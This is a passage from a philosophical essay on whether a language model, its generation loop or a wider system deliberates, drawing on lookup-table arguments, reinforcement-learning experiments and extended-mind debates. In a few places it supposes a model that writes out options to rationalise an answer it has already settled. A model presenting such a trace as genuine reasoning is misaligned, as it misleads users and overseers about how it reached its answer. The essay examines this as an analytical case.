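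A small version could imitate a model that solves 24 puzzles. There are 1,820 of them, and if the user always asks in the same words and the sampler always picks the most probable token, each puzzle has exactly one trace. At a hundred tokens per trace, the table needs only

$$1{,}820 \times 100 = 182{,}000 \text{ entries,}$$

which would fit on an old mobile phone. It would write "go back to 4, 9, 10, 13" at just the right moment. But if a researcher changed "28, too big" to "27, too big", the table would have no entry for the altered text and would stop. Its traces are recordings, so the comparisons in them don't settle anything.

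A complete table is a more serious problem. For every text of up to a hundred tokens, including all the altered ones, it stores what the network would have written next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it needs about $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ entries. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) similarly estimates that Block's machine would need $10^{400}$ entries to store one reply to each possible conversation of 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If a complete table could exist, it would respond to every edit exactly as the network does, and no experiment on traces could distinguish the two.

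Sloman would call the table reactive, since he says the same of any system with a stored response for each situation. The table also fails the first requirement, because every opening it could write was stored before anyone asked about 4, 9, 10 and 13. A defender of the loop could instead accept that the table deliberates, and would concede little by doing so, since nobody will ever build one. But the table's text would contain the same options and the same record of failures as the network's, so anyone who excludes the table has to appeal to what happens inside a pass. That appeal gives more support to the view that the network deliberates than to the view that the loop does.

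Real language models are not tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity for memorisation is limited. Choi turns the difference into a measure called intelligence density. For a system with $N$ independent outputs and a full description $C$ bits long, it is

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log N}{C}.$$

Each answer added to a table lengthens its description, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. Choi estimates that the standard method of multiplication needs about 800 bits, and because it works for numbers of any length, its density rises without limit. In Choi's terms, a system with the method knows multiplication, while a system with a table has memorised it. This criterion is a reasonable way to exclude tables, but it doesn't test for deliberation, since multiplying involves no choice between alternatives.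 It also doesn't help with four-number puzzles, because it requires a domain that can keep growing and there is a fixed number of these puzzles.

### Capacities and runs

One reply to the objection is that deliberation happens in particular runs. Being able to deliberate doesn't mean a system is deliberating, just as being able to play the piano doesn't mean someone is playing. The objection therefore makes an invalid inference from what simple controllers can compute to what they are doing. Choi similarly treats universality as a property of an interpreter, not of intelligence, so a universal Turing machine with no program scores zero for intelligence. The reply also handles Sprevak's Mayan calendar example, because a program that never runs might be part of someone's standing capacities but can't be a deliberation.

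This fits language models well, because the same network and sampler can search for an answer to one question and rationalise an answer to the next. But it doesn't make deliberation rare. A universal machine whose head has thirty rules can run a planning program from its tape, and it will work through plans as faithfully as any other computer, though very slowly. The objector can therefore restate the complaint in terms of runs and say that far too many of them qualify.

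It is also hard to say what belongs to a run. Suppose a monkey at a typewriter happened to type the trace for 24, word for word. To explain why the monkey didn't deliberate, we would have to say what would have happened if it had typed a different result for 23 + 9 − 4, and that depends on the monkey, not on the text. For a language model, it depends mostly on the weights. So whether a run counts as deliberation depends partly on dispositions the system had before the run began. The reply still holds, but we can't assess a run without knowing what produced it.

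### Accepting that deliberation is cheap

Another reply is to accept that deliberation is common and comes in degrees. A simple chess program lists its legal moves and the opponent's answers to each, scores the resulting positions by counting pieces, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. It would have played a different move if the positions had scored differently, and it meets all four requirements more clearly than the trace for 24 does.

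Sloman counts a program that checks the contents of a register as a trivial case of introspection. He contrasts it with systems that observe themselves while other processes run and describe their own states in terms they can use for many purposes. We can accept the trivial case and still find the others more interesting. Deliberation could likewise vary in how many options a system builds, how complex they are, how many it can keep at once and how many subjects they cover. A chess program builds far more options than a reasoning model, but it can't draft three designs for an experiment.

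This reply weakens step 4 of the objection, because it can matter which thing has a property even when the property is common. Digestion is common, for example, but it makes sense to ask whether the stomach or the animal digests. Similarly, if even a chess program deliberates, we can still ask whether a language model's network could meet the requirements for deliberation without the rest of the loop.

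The drawback is that "deliberate" loses some of its meaning. People who say that a model thought a problem over usually mean that it did more than a chess program does, and they may trust its answer more as a result. Meeting the four requirements doesn't justify that trust, because a system can build several options, compare them by a foolish standard and choose the worst.

A scale of degrees also can't replace the requirements. A model that rationalises a settled answer might write many complex options on any subject, and so do well on every measure suggested above, even though its comparison of them wouldn't affect the answer.

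### Adding conditions

Someone who finds this standard for deliberation too loose could also require that later steps use the content of earlier ones, or that the system evaluate its options and revise its errors.

The condition about content excludes the word-pair generator, filler and rationalisation. Millière and Buckner describe a sharper version from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A network that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has made a *content-specific* connection, which depends on those particular words. By contrast, the rule that leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" works the same way whatever A and B are about. There is good evidence that transformers can learn such general procedures. Millière and Buckner report that a transformer trained on simple programs began with shallow tricks tied to particular content and ended with a mechanism for following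 chains of variables, whatever the variables and values. In full language models, though, conflicting knowledge about the world can override a general circuit for syllogisms.

Old-fashioned software meets this condition better than any language model, and is also good at evaluating options and backing out of mistakes. A page of code can solve every 24 puzzle by making a first move, trying everything that could follow, and returning to the start if nothing works. These conditions exclude some of the seven cases, but they make it only slightly harder for a system to count as deliberating.

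Paul Boghossian's condition on inference, which he called the Taking Condition in 2014, is more demanding. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. In his example, as Wright (2012) presents it, someone remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and infers that the streets are wet. The chess program and the page of code presumably fail the condition, since they don't take anything to support anything.

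The taking condition may exclude too much. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Boghossian distinguishes several grades of inference, and grants that quick, effortless cases like the one about the rain seem to involve no taking state, although an adult could form the relevant thought. If people can infer without such a state, it seems unfair to demand one at every step of a trace. The condition is more plausible for slow, careful reasoning, which is the kind at issue here. But if taking were itself a judgment that the thinker had to infer, it would require a further taking, leading to a regress like Ryle's.

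Wright also asks whether Boghossian is analysing the wrong thing, because inferring is not always the same as coming to a conclusion. The distinction matters for deliberation because someone can work out what would follow from a plan and then reject the plan, drawing inferences without accepting what they led to. The same happens with 10 + 13 in the trace for 24.

It would still be useful to know whether models do anything like taking one thing to support another. A researcher could change the target in the prompt from 24 to 28 and keep the trace up to "23 + 9 − 4 = 28". A model that treats a result as evidence for or against an opening should then report success, whereas one that has only learned that "too big" tends to come next in such places would still write "too big". Passing this test would not meet Boghossian's condition, which concerns a thinker with attitudes, but it would rule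 out the crudest alternative, which is that the model has only learned this pattern.

### Two models in the same kind of loop

Language models have to learn most of what these extra conditions demand. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how much that learning matters by training two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, with 250 steps and four sampled attempts at each puzzle, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

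Gandhi and colleagues had another language model search the written attempts for four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Around step 30, Qwen's attempts became much longer and more accurate, and it began to check and backtrack more often. Llama rarely showed these habits at any point in training. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts.

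Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the habits made the difference. Experiments that changed Llama itself provide better evidence. The researchers first trained it on sample solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Samples that included backtracking improved Llama greatly, enough to match or exceed the original Qwen. In two control conditions, the samples had either an empty chain of thought or a row of placeholder tokens as long as the real solutions, and Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%. Samples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as samples with correct answers. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further training on mathematical web pages selected to emphasise the same habits.

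This is good evidence against step 3 of the objection. Llama had a writable store from the beginning but searched poorly with it until it learned how. The evidence covers only small models and one game, and a classifier applied to written attempts can't show whether a written check affected the answer. The controls do show that extra tokens alone were not enough.

Another result complicates the case for the loop. Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer explicit checks, such as a remark that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Instead, it wrote out one attempt after another until it found the right solution. The network presumably still compared each attempt with the target, but internally rather than in the text.

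### Who gets the credit

These findings create a dilemma for anyone who answers the objection by adding conditions. If the structure of a loop is enough to satisfy the conditions, deliberation remains easy to achieve. If only a well-trained network can satisfy them, deliberation is harder to achieve, but it seems to be due to the network, with the loop as the setting in which the network works. The complete lookup table raises the same worry, because it differs from a network only in what happens inside a pass.

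Choi gives most of the credit to the fixed rule. Choi compares a transformer to a man who can only add single digits but can multiply large numbers by adding repeatedly on a scratchpad. The scratchpad is outside him, and so is the loop, which is just the pattern of his repeated use of the scratchpad. Similarly, Choi claims that the rule book in Searle's Chinese room must know, but declines to say that the room as a whole does. Yet Choi also argues that a system without iteration can't know anything in the required sense. By that standard, the rule would not know multiplication if nobody ever applied it repeatedly, so it is odd to exclude the repetition from the thing that knows.

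The best way out of the dilemma is to separate what explains a capacity from what has it. If one runner is faster than another because her heart pumps more blood, her heart explains the difference, but it doesn't run. Similarly, trained weights can explain why one model backtracks and another doesn't, even if only the running loop backtracks, because backtracking takes many passes and a record of the abandoned attempt.

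The explanation for a difference also depends on what was held fixed. Gandhi and colleagues kept the kind of loop fixed and varied the network's training, so the differences they found had to come from the networks. When Wu and colleagues changed only the sampler, two of their three models did better, and that improvement had to come from the loop. A successful search depends on both the network and the loop, somewhat as a field's area depends on both its length and its width, so it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible.

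A critic can fairly answer that the runner was an easy case because we already knew that people run and hearts don't, whereas here what deliberates is in dispute. The distinction shows that facts about training don't establish that the network deliberates, but it doesn't establish that the loop does. The loop's defenders also lose an argument, because the text could explain much of a model's success without being part of what deliberates.

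A defender therefore needs another way to identify the bearer. The definition suggests that it should be whatever does all the building, keeping, comparing and settling. On a hard problem, a single pass can't do all four, and the weights keep no options between passes. The text keeps options but can't build or compare them. The running network and the text can do all four together, even when the network compares options without writing the comparison out, as Qwen apparently did. A supporter of the embedded view will reply that the network does all four over time by using the text, and the definition alone can't rule that out.

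Miyazono (2017), in *Does functionalism entail extended mind?*, faces a similar choice about Otto and attributes the beliefs in his notebook to a hybrid system made up of Otto and the notebook. Miyazono holds that the functionalist argument shows that this system has the beliefs, not that Otto does, and gives the same reply to Sprevak's radical cases. This is a little hard to accept for Otto, because he is already a believer and the hybrid would be a second one in the same place. A network has a weaker claim to be a deliberator on its own, at least on problems too long for a single pass.

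## The objection that the loop has no clear boundary

Even if few systems deliberate, those that do might include far too much. The argument for counting the context as part of the deliberation is that it keeps the options available and later passes depend on it. But the user wrote the first part of the context, and may have written half of it by the end of a long conversation. Many systems also add documents from a search program, results from a code tool, files from earlier sessions and comments from a second model. If later passes depend on all of these, it is hard to see why the model's own text should belong to the deliberator and the rest should not. Philosophers of the extended mind call this problem *cognitive bloat*.

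Suppose the model working on 4, 9, 10 and 13 has a calculator, keeps its failed openings in a file on a remote server, and uses a second model to rate its ideas. The user has also pasted in a long, irrelevant page about the history of card games. A good boundary should exclude the page, include the file, and place the user, the calculator and the second model sensibly inside or outside the loop.

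### Reading and writing as boundaries

The easiest boundary to draw is around whatever the network reads. This prevents the bloat because it includes the user's words but not the user. But it also includes the page about card games, and it can exclude the file of failed openings. If ordinary code checks that file and blocks repeated attempts, the failed openings affect the search without the network reading them.

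We could reply that the page is part of the loop but not part of the deliberation. That seems right, since a process need not use every part of the machine it runs on. But then being in the context isn't enough to make a text part of the deliberation, so we still need a criterion for which texts are.

Another option is to count only the text that the loop itself wrote. This excludes the prompt, the page and the second model's comments, and it resembles the condition that Otto endorsed his notebook's entries when he wrote them. But the network's probabilities depend on the tokens, not on who wrote them. If a person types "10 + 13 = 23" where the sampler would have picked the same tokens, every later pass goes as it would have anyway. It would be strange if the sum were part of the deliberation only when the sampler picked it.

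Authorship matters to the first requirement for deliberation, building options, because a process that is given all its options hasn't built any. It matters much less to keeping and comparing them, since people often deliberate about options that someone else suggested.

### Fast enough to be memory

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) draw the line by speed. They study language agents, which are models that work through a task in repeated steps and can use tools. An agent often queries its external memory only once per turn, because the query has to travel over a network. If memory may take up a share $\beta$ of the total time, a step of reasoning lasts $r$ seconds and a lookup costs $c$ seconds, the agent can afford

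$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

lookups per step. With one-second steps and a tenth of the time for memory, this comes to 0.36 lookups for a typical cloud database and about 950 for a store inside the agent's own program. Khan and Lipizzi propose that a store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory to the extent that lookups are cheap relative to a step. It becomes part of that memory when the loop is built to consult it.

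In one test of whether lookup speed affects results, two small OpenAI models received 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates. The models saw only the last four exchanges, so earlier alerts dropped out of their context. Before each investigation, ordinary code checked a store to see whether the agent had already done it, but only if that turn's lookups took no more than 100 milliseconds in total. The agents never repeated an investigation when the store was fast, but when each lookup was delayed by 110 milliseconds, no check fit within the limit and they repeated an average of 7.2 out of a possible 12 investigations.

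The delay didn't change the store's answers. It only prevented the code from asking, so the result depends on the limit that the designers chose. When they raised the limit to 500 milliseconds for one of the models, the average fell to 1.6. Copying the store's contents into the prompt once per turn led to only about half a repeated investigation on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the fast store's result. Khan and Lipizzi say that their measurements stand without the philosophy, and they don't claim to refute Adams and Aizawa's point that coupling is not constitution. (Khan also developed the store they tested.)

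Speed is a poor criterion for drawing the boundary of deliberation. Suppose an operator moves an agent to hardware ten times slower, and every token and every lookup stays the same. A cloud database that was too slow to belong to the agent's working memory would now be fast enough. Khan and Lipizzi accept this kind of consequence because they think working memory has always been relative to a thinker's pace. They may be right about working memory, but the time an agent takes to compare two plans has no bearing on whether the comparison settled the outcome.

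Another of their experiments illustrates that speed isn't sufficient either. Agents planned a trip with such a short context that the user's five requirements dropped out of view. They recalled none of them without a memory aid, and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with a fast store, depending on the model. The store had kept everything it received, but the agents read it only once, eight items at a time, and duplicates took up some of the eight places. Khan and Lipizzi therefore don't count this store as extended working memory, although it was just as fast. Agents that had to restate the requirements at the end of every reply recalled all five every time, using only their own text.

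### Consulted or bypassed

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) makes actual consultation the condition for a store to count as part of the thinker. The theorem itself treats the context as a page of limited size and gives the number of pages an agent must load to find one item in a store of $N$ pages. If nothing indicates what is on each page, the agent needs $(N+1)/2$ loads on average. With an index that divides the store into $b$ parts at each level, it needs at most $\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$. For 1,000 pages and ten branches, that is about 500 loads on average without the index and at most four with it. The theorem applies a classic database result to language models and does not establish which stores are part of a thinker.

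Mainen's experiments are more relevant. GPT-4o-mini had to look up entries in a store of 500 random codes, ten to a page. It read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with it. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which shows that the model was using the index.

When the store held 200 encyclopedia entries under a two-level index, the model answered only 27% of questions correctly. In at least half the runs, it never opened a page of entries and instead generated answers from what it had learned in training, usually until it ran out of tokens. Mainen attributes this to the familiar content, because the same kind of index worked well for numbers and random codes. But a one-level index gave perfect accuracy on 200 encyclopedia entries, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

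Mainen concludes that an external store extends a model's cognition only if the model consults it and treats it as authoritative. Neither the theorem nor the experiments establish this interpretation. Requiring the model to treat the store as authoritative is too strong a condition for deliberation, as is requiring Otto to endorse his notebook automatically. The consultation condition is more useful because it excludes the page about card games and fits the requirement that the comparison settle the outcome. But it still includes too much, since someone choosing between two walks may check the weather forecast without the forecaster having deliberated about her walk.

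### A boundary based on the work done

The definition of deliberation suggests a narrower boundary, under which something is part of a particular deliberation if it does some of the building, keeping, comparing or settling in that run.

| Item | Network reads it | Loop wrote it | Fast | Consulted | Work in the deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | States the target |
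| Page on card games | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
| Calculator | Only its results | No | Usually | Yes | Helps build options |
| File of failed openings | Only if loaded | Yes | No | Yes | Keeps options |
| Second model | Only its ratings | No | No | Yes | Compares options |

The page on card games is outside the loop, while the file and the second model are inside it. The calculator is borderline, because an opening isn't complete until someone works out what remains after 10 + 13, but the calculator does this without regard to the puzzle. The prompt is also borderline, because it contains the standard for the comparison but doesn't do the comparing.

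A user who only sets the puzzle is outside the loop, but one who proposes openings and explains why others fail is doing some of the deliberating, much as two friends planning a holiday by text message deliberate together. So the criterion sometimes includes the user, but only for work on the question at hand, which seems a much less alarming kind of bloat.

However, if the second model compares the options, the deliberation doesn't belong only to the original network, its context and its sampler. A defender who says that it belongs to a larger system containing the loop can't also say that the loop is the deliberator in every case.

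### Traces with more than one author

Suppose one model writes the trace for 24 as far as "go back to 4, 9, 10, 13", and another model with different weights finishes it. The first model builds an opening and rejects it, and the second builds another and accepts it, so neither does all the work that leads to the answer.

On the criterion above, the whole sequence deliberated, with two networks taking turns. We can call this one loop with a replaced part or two loops that shared a text, and the choice doesn't seem to change anything about the deliberation. A committee can likewise still reach its decision if a member resigns halfway through and a successor reads the minutes. But how much each network contributes matters. If the original model had already found (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and the replacement only wrote "So the answer is", the replacement did little more than record the result.

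The handover may also lose results that the first network computed but never wrote down, because the second network receives only the text. Researchers could use this to measure how much of a deliberation the text contains. They could stop many of the first network's traces halfway and compare how well each network finishes them. To control for differences in ability, they could also have the second network start from the puzzle alone. If the first network had a large advantage only on traces it had started, much of the unfinished work would have been outside the text, or in a style of writing that only the first network could use well.

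Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) suggests a more extreme mixture, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet take turns writing single tokens. Congdon hasn't tried it but expects the text to stay coherent. If such a pair solved the puzzle by rejecting one opening and trying another, neither network would have written a complete option. It would be easier to say that the arrangement deliberated than to say which network did.

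In the other hard case, a person edits the trace. What the person adds makes a difference:

- If she inserts "Try 13 − 9", she has supplied an option. The loop still has to work out where it leads and check the result against 24, so it does most of the deliberating.
- If she inserts "The second plan is better" after two finished plans, and the model simply adopts it, the comparison that settled the outcome was hers. If she typed it at random, there was no comparison.
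- If the model checks her sentence and rejects it, the loop's own comparison settled the outcome after all.

If a surgeon stimulated a patient's brain so that the thought "I could take the train" occurred to her, and she then weighed the train against the car, we would say that she deliberated. If the surgeon instead gave her an irresistible conviction that the train was better, we would hesitate to say so. The thought is in her head in both cases, so whether she deliberated depends on what she does with it.

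Macar and colleagues found that sentences researchers write for models often have little effect on them, so an edit may have less influence than its place in the trace suggests. Reversing her verdict in other runs would show whether it determined the outcome.

### What lasts through a conversation

These cases raise the question of what stays the same while machines and models change. Philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking what a user is talking to. David Chalmers, a co-author of "The Extended Mind", argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory.

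*Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the model itself as a poor candidate because it doesn't change over a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. A copy running on particular hardware is also a poor candidate, because several machines may handle one conversation. Chalmers then considers a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation regardless of hardware, but a service may switch between a standard and a reasoning model partway through. He therefore arrives at the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before.

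The thread view agrees with the case for the loop that the network alone isn't the answer and that the text connects the steps. A thread also survives the handover between two models. But a thread lasts for a whole conversation, which may contain fifty deliberations or none, while a loop may run for only a hundred tokens to solve one puzzle. Chalmers is also asking what we talk to, and he attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it. As Congdon quotes him, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have these. So being a thread doesn't imply deliberating.

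At first it seems obvious to Congdon that we talk to a combination of weights, context and inference algorithm, which is closer to the loop. Later he proposes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens, each produced by the weights and the context at that moment. Such a thread can't be a deliberator, because nothing that lasts for one token can build two options and compare them.

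Jonathan Birch is more sceptical. In *AI Consciousness* (2025), quoted by Keeling and Street (2026) in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he argues that the companion users seem to meet is an illusion. He says each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and one might take place in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Only a textual record connects them, and that is not the kind of psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time. He compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom has a full transcript of the earlier visits but is still a different person.

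Birch adds that many models route their input among sub-networks, called experts. This does little to strengthen his objection, because the routing happens token by token inside a network whose parts developers train together. His main point may well be correct, but a defender of the loop can accept it, because deliberation needs less continuity than friendship does. If one doctor lists two possible diagnoses and the next rules one out with a blood test, the patient has seen two different doctors, but they have deliberated about her illness through the notes. Birch's steps are also whole turns in a conversation, whereas a model typically works through a puzzle within one reply, using a cache as well as the text.

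His argument does rule out one reading of the claim. If deliberation requires a lasting subject who weighs the options, a record passed between data centres doesn't provide one. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly objects that systems can "stage continuity" by carrying text forward without any state that constrains what they generate. Whether the text constrains the rest of a deliberation is partly an empirical question, and experiments on altered traces show that it often does.

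*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the more specific worry that an agent might correctly state its role, goals and limits on different turns without all of them ever being active together. Similarly, a model might describe either of two plans when asked, yet never consider both when making one decision. Any boundary drawn around the context would then include both plans, even though the model hadn't compared them.

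### Characters in the conversation

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch. They think the character a user talks to, such as the helpful assistant, exists in the conversation and not inside the network. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has mental states if attributing them to it is an efficient and reliable way to predict its behaviour.

They compare chatting with a model to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen, but we can do it at least as well by attributing them to Roberta, so we don't need to count the queen as an extra mind. They argue that a language model is different because there is no coherent mind behind the character to which we could attribute the desires instead. The character also isn't merely the user's projection, like Wilson, the volleyball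 in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can test their predictions about an assistant, but two castaways who tried to predict what Wilson would do could never find out who was right.

Because the character is in the conversation, it can survive a change of model, just as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a different man plays him. The argument depends on Dennett's view of mental states, which Keeling and Street don't try to prove. They also take no position on whether characters are conscious.

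They agree with the case for the loop that we shouldn't look for the thinker inside the network alone. But a character isn't the same thing as a loop, since one loop can write a dialogue in which two characters argue about a plan, or solve a 24 puzzle without portraying anyone in particular. The test for having a character also differs from the test for deliberation. On their view, a complete lookup table that produced the same conversation would presumably have the same character, because it would be just as predictable. But it would fail the first requirement for deliberation, since it builds nothing for the occasion.

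Their view also draws a wider boundary that includes users, because users help to sustain the characters they talk to. Whether a user takes part in the loop's deliberation depends on what the user contributes to that deliberation. Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend for months may do a great deal to sustain its character but nothing to help it choose between 10 + 13 and 13 − 9.

### Whether a vague boundary matters

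One reply to the whole objection is that vague boundaries are normal, as with the edge of a mountain. A person deciding where to live may make lists, talk to her sister and sleep on it. We still say she deliberated, even though nobody can say exactly which remarks and notes were part of the deliberation.

This is a good reply to the complaint about borderline cases such as the calculator, but it doesn't answer the charge of bloat, which is that the reasons for including the text would, if applied consistently, include almost everything. A vague boundary is harmless only if some things are clearly inside it and others clearly outside. The criterion based on work done meets this condition because it includes the record of failed openings and excludes the power supply and the page on card games.

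The woman deciding where to live is at the centre of her deliberation, however vague its edges are. She started it, will act on it, and would still be there if she lost her lists. The loop has no such centre. The best substitute is the passes and the text they produce, because they take part in every step of an ordinary trace. In the 24 puzzle without tools, they carry out nearly all the deliberation, so it is reasonable to call the loop the deliberator. The centre is much harder to find when an agent spends a week on a project with files, code tools and three other models. That deliberation may belong to the whole group, with each model's loop carrying out only part of it.
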